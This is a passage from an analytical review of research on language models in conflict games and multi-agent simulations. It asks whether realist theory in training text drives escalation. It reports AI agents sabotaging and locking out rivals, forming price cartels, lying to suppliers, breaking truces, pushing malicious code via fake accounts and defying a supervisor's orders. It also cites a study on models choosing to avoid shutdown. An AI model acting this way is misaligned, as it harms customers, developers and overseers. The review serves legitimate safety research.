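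This explanation is also untested, since Touchent could not inspect the training data. No model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. The explanation also does not account for why Claude Sonnet 4.6 never launched in French when Alpha was far ahead, just as in Japanese, although French has no comparable vocabulary. In French it mostly called the strike disproportionate, while in Japanese it wrote more about the victims. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026), which ran a simulated maritime crisis in different languages with six models, attributes the effect of language to particular training methods and model designs.

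Comparing finished models cannot reveal much more than this. As Jensen and colleagues note about their nuclear benchmark, developers do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot tell why the models differ.

### Changing the training text

Researchers can avoid this limitation by training models themselves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, changing only the training text about AI. They then told each version that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of two-option dilemmas. The misaligned option usually offered something tempting, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The researchers had written the added documents around the dilemmas in the first column of figures, but not those in the second.

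| Training text | Dilemmas covered by the added documents | Other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the text. The results are causal evidence that training text about AI can change how a model acts when told it is an AI. The evidence is strongest for examples of good behavior, which also improved choices in dilemmas the documents had not covered. Examples of bad behavior had a small effect that did not extend to those dilemmas.

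All four versions then went through the same additional training in following instructions and avoiding harm. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the version trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version trained on text about well-behaved AI. The version trained on text about misaligned AI also ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. A model trained on text full of escalation might therefore not be escalatory once its developer has finished training it. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so they cannot say how much of any difference was due to chance.

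They did not test realism. Their dilemmas have no rival or anarchy, and they changed what the models read about AI rather than about states. This could matter because a model might learn from Kahn how a president behaves in a crisis without applying it to an AI agent competing for computing power.

A comparable test of realism would train one model on text without international relations theory or nuclear strategy, train another on text that includes them, and run both through Chupilkin's four versions of the security dilemma. If adding a third agent made both models more aggressive, the theory in the training text could not be the cause. Each training run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, so the test is expensive but possible. A model of this size can also play such games, since Elbaum and Panter used one with 7 billion parameters to run a whole wargame.

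### Disguised games

Disguising a game takes far fewer resources. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had copies of four older open models play 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. The researchers changed the wording step by step but kept the incentives the same. The table gives the percentage of moves in which the first player cooperated.

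| Wording | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named as the Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Game not named, actions still "Cooperate" and "Defect" | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Actions called "Circle" and "Square" | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

The three larger models always cooperated when the actions had their usual names, but no longer did so consistently when the names changed. The smallest model almost always defected in the named game but often cooperated without the name, so it too was responding to something other than the payoffs.

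The researchers also examined the smallest model's internal layers to see which action it favoured at each stage of processing. With the usual words, the probability of cooperating rose to about 95% in the late layers, then fell to 39% in the last one. With "Circle" and "Square", this late rise disappeared. The rise with the usual words was already present before the model was trained to follow instructions, which suggests that the model learned it from raw text.

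In these models, then, the learned script favoured peace. The larger models cooperated even though the original prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. On six randomly generated social dilemmas with neutral labels, they cooperated in 0% to 39% of moves, which is much closer to what realism predicts. But removing the familiar words did not make the models careful strategists. Across 48 random games of various kinds, the best model's play came close to an equilibrium in 42% of games, and Llama 3 70B's in none.

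Other cues push models towards the textbook idea of rationality. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gave models the same kinds of games in three forms: realistic stories, stories with explicit payoffs, and payoffs alone. Adding payoffs to the stories made equilibrium choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken 7.7 percentage points more common. With payoffs alone, the vast majority of models defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Chupilkin's prompt doesn't use the words "cooperate" and "defect", but it ranks the outcomes explicitly, which may have made the models more likely to attack.

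### Payoffs that reverse the textbook answer

A model can still recognise a disguised game by its structure. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026) kept the familiar words but reversed the payoffs, so that "defect" became the action that helps both players. The table gives the percentage of 20 runs in which a model chose "defect", or its neutral equivalent, in the first round, with the standard payoffs and then with the reversed ones.

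| Model | Game named | Not named, usual action words | Neutral labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0 → 0 | 0 → 35 | 5 → 100 |
| GPT-4o, answering at once | 0 → 0 | 0 → 70 | 25 → 70 |
| Mistral Nemo, reasoning first | 0 → 0 | 10 → 15 | 11 → 75 |
| Mistral Nemo, answering at once | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 90 |

When the prompt named the game, both models chose "cooperate" every time, even when the payoffs were reversed so that the word meant betraying the other player. Their explanations cited tit for tat. A selfish player would have had reason to switch from "defect" to "cooperate" when the payoffs were reversed, so never switching suggests that the models followed the word rather than the payoffs. With neutral labels, both models usually changed their choice along with the payoffs.

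Ong suggests that reasoning may strengthen a model's presumptions, because GPT-4o adapted in 35% of runs of the unnamed game when it reasoned first and in 70% when it did not. With 20 runs each, a gap at least that large would occur about 6% of the time if reasoning had no effect. Both models are also old, and Ong did not test the newer ones trained to reason at length.

The same method would suit the security dilemma. An experimenter could cross the wording with the payoffs, which gives the following predictions:

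| | Attacking pays | Holding back pays, whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| "Attack" and "do nothing" | Script and incentives both predict attack | Only a realist script predicts attack |
| Neutral labels | Incentives predict attack | Neither predicts attack |

Chupilkin's experiment tests only the top left cell, where the two explanations predict the same result. Lorè and colleagues came close to testing the top right cell when they had models play Harmony under an international relations framing, but two of their four models played erratically, which makes the results hard to interpret. No one seems to have tested all four cells with a conflict game.

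Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that models reason about their situation. They note that all the models in their tournaments had learned the literature on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, yet OpenAI's models kept cooperating when matches were short and Gemini did not. The models also faced opponents they could not identify in advance, some of which played partly at random, so memorised moves would not have been enough. This is a good argument against rote repetition. It is a weaker argument against the possibility that the models applied theory learned from text, since a model can apply a theory it has read to a case it has never seen, and cooperating less when a match is likely to end soon is itself a lesson from that literature.

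### Models trained on old text

A model trained only on text from before a theory existed could not have learned that theory. *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests using such models to keep agents from recognising an experiment. One of the largest is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from English text published before 1930. Schelling, Kahn and Waltz all wrote later, and the Prisoner's Dilemma dates from 1950. Telling a modern model to forget everything after 1930 does not replace such a model, because later knowledge still affects its answers.

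In *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), 240 participants talked with either Talkie or GPT-5.5. Those who talked with Talkie became less inclined to believe that people used to be more moral. Nobody appears to have placed a model like Talkie in a conflict game.

The result of such a game would be hard to interpret. Yakura and colleagues point out that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff date. Talkie is smaller than current leading models and worse at following long conversations, so a difference in aggression could have several causes. A fair comparison would need two models of the same size and design, one trained on text up to 1930 and the other on later text as well. Even then, the older text would include Thucydides, Hobbes and accounts of the naval race before the First World War, so the comparison could show what modern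 theory adds, but not how a model would behave without any realist ideas.

### When the script is the cause

Reinforcement learners trained without any text learned to attack when food was scarce, so exposure to realist writing is not necessary for that pattern. Language models could still produce it for a different reason. Exposure to the theory is not sufficient for attack either, since Sonnet's training text presumably covered the security dilemma and the model remained peaceful throughout Chupilkin's baseline.

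The confound also matters less for predicting what AI agents will do than for testing a theory of states. Future agents will probably learn from the same books and articles, so a tendency to repeat realism would be a real cause of their behavior. *The PIMMUR Principles* therefore exempts studies concerned only with how a group of machines behaves. Barrie and Törnberg note that theory can also influence people. They cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcomes economic theory predicts, and the sociologist Anthony Giddens's observation that social science changes the practices it describes.

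This argument works better for absorption than for recognition. Models that escalate because of what they have learned about crises in general will probably make the same associations in a real crisis. But models that attack because they recognise a textbook game may not recognise one in a real dispute, which has no payoff table or announced last round. The models tested by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos behaved very differently under the same incentives when two words were changed, so a war rate measured in a recognisable game could be too high or too low for real disputes.

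Panda and Reddie therefore want strategists to write more about restraint, ending wars and tolerating defeat, partly because language models will be trained on it. The experiment by Tice and colleagues makes it plausible that such writing could help, but they added about 2,800 documents for each dilemma, nearly all generated by other language models.

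## What small simulations can and cannot show about conflict among capable AI systems

Most of these experiments took place in worlds with a few agents, a short list of actions and no consequences after the last round. Such simulations are good at showing that a behaviour can occur, sometimes good at showing what makes it more common, and poor at predicting how often it will occur among capable AI systems working in real markets and computer networks.

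### Possibility, direction and frequency

One clear case shows that a behaviour is possible. The only armed learner in DeepMind's commons drove off neighbours that could not attack it, so an agent can learn to exclude others by force even when they pose no threat. A run of peaceful games proves much less. Sonnet stayed peaceful in all 20 of Chupilkin's baseline games, but a model that goes to war in 14% of games would still have no wars in 20 games about 5% of the time. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean a thousand fights a day if agents met a million times a day, and 20 games would almost never include one.

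To show that a condition makes conflict more common, an experimenter has to change that condition alone. The effect should also hold in other settings, and some effects do not. Larger networks made learners defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, and looking further ahead encouraged attacks in Gathering but supports cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A result is most likely to hold in a new setting when its cause is known and is also present there. Agents in Gathering attacked more when a hit removed the rival for longer, because the shooter then had more time alone with the apples. One would expect the same of a software agent that benefits from disabling a competitor, but not of one that doesn't.

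Frequency is harder because it depends on how often agents get into each kind of situation:

P(conflict) = Σ P(situation) × P(conflict | situation)

A simulation can estimate how often agents fight when their tasks are incompatible, but only for the few situations its designer chose. The overall rate of conflict also depends on how often encounters involve incompatible tasks, which nobody knows. Suppose that agents fight in half of the encounters where their tasks are incompatible and never fight otherwise. A simulation of incompatible tasks would then show a 50% rate of fighting, however rare such encounters are outside it. If one encounter in ten involves incompatible tasks, 5% of all encounters end in a fight. If only one in a thousand does, the figure is 0.05%.

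*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, reports that even the most advanced models in the GovSim simulation sustained their shared resource in only 54% of cases. That rate comes from three invented resources under one set of rules, so it does not predict how many real fisheries AI agents would deplete.

Real data could help calibrate such figures, but of the simulated strategic games and social dilemmas that *The PIMMUR Principles* could assess on this point, only 32% used data from real human societies as a reference. Those data can calibrate a simulation of people, but predicting conflict among AI agents would require records of what deployed agents do when their interests clash.

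### What the small worlds leave out

In nearly all the language-model experiments, the prompt lists attack as an option. A real agent would have to think of attacking and work out how. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of Claude agents in more realistic settings, and one experiment shows that agents can do both.

According to 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！* (2026), a Chinese news report on the experiment, three agents running on the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript) on a shared machine. Only one version could run in the end, and none of the agents knew about the others at first. When their work kept disappearing, they assumed sabotage. They wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs, disguised those scripts, and locked one another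 out of the machine. The experimenters created the conflict and gave the agents enough access to fight, so the experiment shows that such fights are possible but not that they are common.

Scarcity is usually fixed as well. Players in Gathering cannot plant apples, whereas a company that runs short of computing power can buy more or make better use of what it has. Agents in *Artificial Leviathan* could farm, but their prompt instructed them to rob when hungry. Most of these simulations also give agents no way out of a conflict, though a real agent might move its work to another machine, take a different task or tell its operator about the problem. Being unable to produce more resources or leave a conflict probably makes the simulated agents more aggressive.

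Losing has little lasting effect in a simulation. In the game Gathering, a removed player returns after a fixed number of steps, and a language model that starts a nuclear war in one game carries no damage into the next. This makes attacking less risky, but it also gives agents less to fear from one another, so it could make conflict either more or less likely. The reset is partly realistic for software, since an operator can restart an agent from a saved copy, but the money, data or access that the agent lost may be harder to recover.

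The simulations also differ from real settings in how agreements are enforced. In most of the conflict games nothing enforces a promise, while the experiments with contracts enforce every promise perfectly. Real agents fall between these extremes. Their owners can sign contracts and go to court, and a payment system can hold money until both sides have delivered, but an agent that breaks an informal deal may face no penalty.

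Many experiments also use copies of one model for all the agents, which could make cooperation easier. *Multi-Agent Risks* describes an argument that an agent facing a near-copy of itself can treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do. Suppose the two play a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4, and the copy makes the same choice with probability m. The expected payoff is 3m for cooperating and m + 4(1 − m) for defecting, so cooperating is better when m is above two thirds. The reasoning is controversial because one agent's choice does not cause the other's.

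Copies of one model also share conventions. *Multi-Agent Risks* reports a driving test in which ordinary models failed to clear a path for an emergency vehicle in 2 of 40 simulations. When one model had been trained on American rules and the other on Indian rules, they failed in 31 of 40. Experiments with copies may therefore miss failures that would occur between agents from different developers. But similarity does not guarantee peace, since the three agents in Anthropic's experiment were copies of one model and still fought.

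### Why rivals usually have something to bargain over

Most of the games also leave out negotiation over the prize itself. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that this negotiation is central to explaining war. Fighting causes losses on both sides, so two rational sides should prefer to settle on terms that match the war's likely outcome.

Suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both of them. If p is A's chance of winning, x is A's share, and c_A and c_B are the costs of war, both sides prefer a deal when

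p − c_A < x < p + c_B

The width of this bargaining range equals the total value that the war would destroy. The result assumes that the sides can divide the prize and that neither seeks risk.

Fearon accepts that anarchy encourages fear and gives states opportunities to use force, but he objects that this alone does not explain why two sides go to war instead of reaching a deal in the bargaining range. He makes the same objection to the security dilemma. If a state knows that its new weapons will provoke an attack, it could bargain instead, and if it does not know, we still have to explain why nobody told it.

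His first explanation is private information. Each side knows more than its rival about its own strength and determination. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.75 and B puts its own at 0.5. A then insists on at least 0.65 and B on at least 0.4. These demands add up to 1.05, so no split satisfies both. Sharing their information would solve the problem if each side could believe the other, but each can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength and determination.

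War can also result from a commitment problem, in which a good deal exists but one side would later have a reason to break it. Suppose a new prize of 1 arrives each year for four years, and a war now would decide who gets all four. A's chance of winning a war will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 after the first year. War now is worth 4 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.5 to B, where 0.1 is what B loses by fighting. If B waits, A can give it at most the whole first prize, worth 1. War would then be worth 3 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.2 to B, so A has no reason to offer more than about 0.2 for the remaining years. Waiting is therefore worth at most about 1.2 to B, and B does better by attacking at once. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave B 1.6 over the four years, but A cannot bind itself to keep it.

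Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power of this kind underlie several sorts of bargaining failure. Rapid progress in AI could produce such shifts between companies and states or between AI systems. But commitment problems do not explain every long conflict. Fearon later pointed out in *Fighting rather than Bargaining* that long conflicts often end in negotiated settlements, so something must have changed to make the promises believable.

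### Which simulations leave room for a deal

In Chupilkin's game, an agent can only attack or do nothing, so the two sides cannot divide anything. *Age of LLM* awards more total points for a fight than for peace, so war is not wasteful there, and better negotiators would still have no bargain to find.

Payne's nuclear crises include territory that the two states could divide, but players lose no points when cities are destroyed. For a player trying only to win, c_A and c_B, the states' losses from war, are therefore effectively zero, and the bargaining range shrinks to a single division of the territory. The models' refusal to make concessions is thus little evidence of how they would bargain if they lost points for the damage war causes.

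Neither standard Diplomacy nor Welfare Diplomacy lets players make binding promises, although Welfare Diplomacy is closer to Fearon's model because its players give up welfare points to maintain armies. Tewolde and colleagues removed that obstacle by enforcing contracts in their experiment. The models then cooperated more, as one would expect if they could find good deals but couldn't trust each other to keep them.

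In Anthropic's experiment the prize looks impossible to divide, since the program can run in only one language. Fearon notes that rivals can get around this by drawing lots, as Mafia bosses reportedly did to share out construction contracts. Three equally matched agents could each accept a one-in-three chance of having their version used, which equals their chance of winning a fight and avoids the damage of fighting. They could also let someone else choose the language.

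新智元 reports that Anthropic ran an experiment on conflict between AI agents 120 times with each model, and that Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. The agents removed their malicious scripts, apologised, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. They had begun by assuming deliberate sabotage, so the fighting seems to have come more from missing information than from an inability to keep promises. The truces were also easier to trust because a human could enforce them.

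In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market built by the company Andon Labs, language models run competing vending machines. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded two rivals not to sell drinks below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. All three models paid $1.50 a bottle.

Undercutting the agreed price is tempting because it pays more in the short run. If every customer buys from the cheapest machine, and equal prices split the customers three ways, keeping the agreement earns each seller about 22 cents per customer ($0.65 ÷ 3). Undercutting earns 64 cents per customer until the others respond. If they respond by permanently cutting their prices to cost, keeping the agreement is better for any seller that values each round at least about two thirds as much as the one before. A vending business that expects to trade for months should easily meet that condition,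 so Sol may have expected its rivals to respond weakly, or may not have looked far ahead.

### Would more capable agents make peace or strike first?

*Multi-Agent Risks* gives several reasons for optimism. More capable systems could search through more possible settlements, check whether others are keeping an agreement, and act as mediators. They might also find new ways to make promises credible, for instance by letting a rival inspect how they make decisions. Such inspection, which people cannot offer, would address both of Fearon's explanations for war. However, much of the work on these methods is still theoretical, and agents could also use them to make threats credible.

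The same survey also warns that conflict between agents with different goals may become worse as capabilities improve, although it expects that failures between agents with the same goal will generally become rarer. The selfish incentives remain, and people will adopt more capable agents to gain an advantage over competitors. If hacking improves faster than computer security, attacks on other systems will require fewer resources and perhaps be harder to detect.

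Both readings fit the bargaining model. Better planners should judge their chances more accurately, which makes a deal easier to find, but they may also fight with smaller losses, which narrows the range of acceptable deals. Suppose two rivals' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 1.15, and their losses from war would total 0.2. A deal is possible because their excess optimism, 0.15, is smaller than those losses. If greater capability halves the excess to 0.075 but cuts the losses to 0.02, no deal is possible. If the losses fall only to 0.1, a deal remains possible.

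An advantage to striking first can leave no split that both sides would accept, even when both judge their chances correctly. In the earlier example, A wins with probability 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1. If whoever strikes first gains another 0.15, A can expect 0.65 from a surprise attack and B can expect 0.45. These add up to 1.1, so under any split at least one side would rather attack. A peaceful split is possible only if the first-strike advantage is no larger than each side's cost of war. Whether capable agents keep the peace may therefore depend on how well their systems can survive a surprise attack, and none of the simulations discussed so far has varied this.

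### The same world with successive models

Running successive models in the same world would test these readings. Affonso's repeated games allow this comparison, and they show no simple trend. Cooperation rose over successive Google models but varied widely among OpenAI's.

Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel in Vending-Bench Arena in early 2026, as Futurism reported. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all used deception and sought power over others to make more money. Opus 4.8, released in May, still joined price cartels, but less often, and Andon Labs found no cases of the other misconduct.

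The improvement did not last. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the next model planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer whose prices it could dictate, and lied to a supplier about a rival offer. In a market with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to start price collusion. Opus 5 followed in July and broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. These counts do not include how many truces each model made, so they cannot show which model broke the largest share of its truces.

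The conduct of Anthropic's models got better and then worse within a few months, which suggests that details of training matter at least as much as general capability. Price collusion also complicates the question, because a model that starts a cartel and keeps to it cooperates peacefully with rival sellers at the expense of customers.

Opus 4.8 may have earned less than the models before it because it behaved better, or because it was less able at some tasks. It also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a test of spatial reasoning with no competitors to deceive. In July's market, GPT-5.6 Sol finished slightly ahead of Opus 5 while breaking far fewer agreements, according to TechFeed. Betrayal was therefore not necessary for success, although one small set of runs cannot show whether it helped.

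In Anthropic's experiment with the shared program, newer and more capable models seem to have been better at ending fights. 송 (2026), in the Korean report *클로드 에이전트 3개 붙이자 자가복제 악성코드로 서로 공격*, writes that copies of Mythos 5 reached truces, while Sonnet and Opus models settled the matter by force. The Chinese commentator 一水 (2026), in *Anthropic曝光多Agent隐患！放一起乱成一锅粥了*, warns that stronger agents may only lock out their rivals faster and hide their tactics better. Mythos Preview's reasoning supports this reading, because it acknowledged that removing its rivals' access could harm real colleagues but justified the step as a way to stop the endless overwriting.

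Even a clear trend in one world may not carry over to another. Mythos 5 nearly always made peace in Anthropic's experiment. But in July 2026 it attacked a real software project during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, and it was the most aggressive model tested after that incident, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute's own analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), concludes that bad conduct in a simulation is important evidence even when a model reasons that the people involved are not real.

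Better reasoning does not reliably produce restraint in military settings either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites tests of 12 models by Xu and colleagues (not the team behind DipLLM), in which stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk of catastrophic actions. Some of the models chose such actions without instruction, even launching nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. These tests were also simulations, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

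### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Few direct observations exist of capable agents fighting each other over money, computing power or access. Vending-Bench is a simulated market, and Anthropic staged the conflict over the shared program. The software project in the July incident belonged to people and was not a rival agent. Anthropic describes true multi-agent systems as in their infancy and says that little is known about how agents behave in complex, real environments.

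The best evidence from real markets concerns much simpler programs. *Multi-Agent Risks* reports that after many German petrol stations adopted automatic pricing around 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets overall. The researchers who studied these prices concluded that the programs had adapted their strategies to collude. The programs were competing for money with no authority to enforce agreements between them, but they raised prices instead of starting a price war.

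This fits Oye's account of cooperation under anarchy, since rival stations compete every day and can quickly respond to a price cut. It is weaker evidence about conflict, because a pricing program cannot disable its competitor. Strange results also need not come from hostility or cooperation. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until they had driven the price of a biology textbook to about $24 million.

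Tests by different organisations can also give conflicting results for the same model. TechFeed reports that, five days before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Anthropic used its standard test environments, while Andon Labs put the model in a long competition for profit. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argued that nobody has established whether models can tell a benchmark from real business as reliably as people can tell a video game from reality. If they cannot, misconduct in a simulated market may well carry over to a real one.

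### Does anarchy describe the position of AI systems?

The case for extending the idea of anarchy to AI systems starts from weak oversight. Anthropic notes that existing institutions assume people can supervise events at human speed, and that agents may come to deal with each other more than people do. An authority that takes a day to respond offers little protection in a fight that ends within four hours, the length of Anthropic's experiment. *Multi-Agent Risks* adds that legal responsibility for an agent's actions is still poorly developed, especially when no human supervises the agent closely.

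The survey's evidence for this is uneven. It defines conflict as any outcome in which some agents could do better without making others worse off, so both a war and an overfished lake count. It cites Lamparth and colleagues for the claim that language models often respond more aggressively than people. In their crisis game, however, the models that stated a decision directly were less aggressive than the human teams.

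There are also good arguments against the comparison. States have no government above them, whereas AI agents have owners who are subject to laws. *Multi-Agent Risks* points out that agents may have to work within existing norms and institutions, and that human oversight can be part of their design. An operator can also inspect an agent's records, change its instructions or replace it, none of which a world government could easily do to a state. Even if agents did live in anarchy, Fearon's argument implies that they would need a further reason to fight, such as private information or promises they could not keep.

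How well the comparison works probably depends on who owns the agents. Two agents owned by the same company have a common authority that can settle their dispute if it notices in time. Agents owned by different companies in one country share courts and regulators. Agents working for rival states come closest to the realist picture because those states have no authority above them. Such agents may also inherit their governments' rivalries, even if they have none of their own.

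Verification is likely to be hardest between states. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though a treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable measurement can show that an AI system will behave as promised, because researchers do not yet understand the inside of such systems well enough to develop one. If they do develop one, AI systems could become easier to trust than states. Until then, rival states would have to rely on promises about AI systems that neither could check.

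Anthropic's shared program would be a suitable setting for measuring how much authority is enough to keep agents from fighting. Experimenters could add an administrator that restores lost access and settles disputes within a minute, an hour or a day, and compare the results with runs that have no administrator. They could also tell the agents about one another from the start. If information alone prevented most fights, missing information would explain the fighting better than anarchy does. If the agents kept fighting until the administrator could enforce a settlement quickly, the comparison with states would be more convincing.
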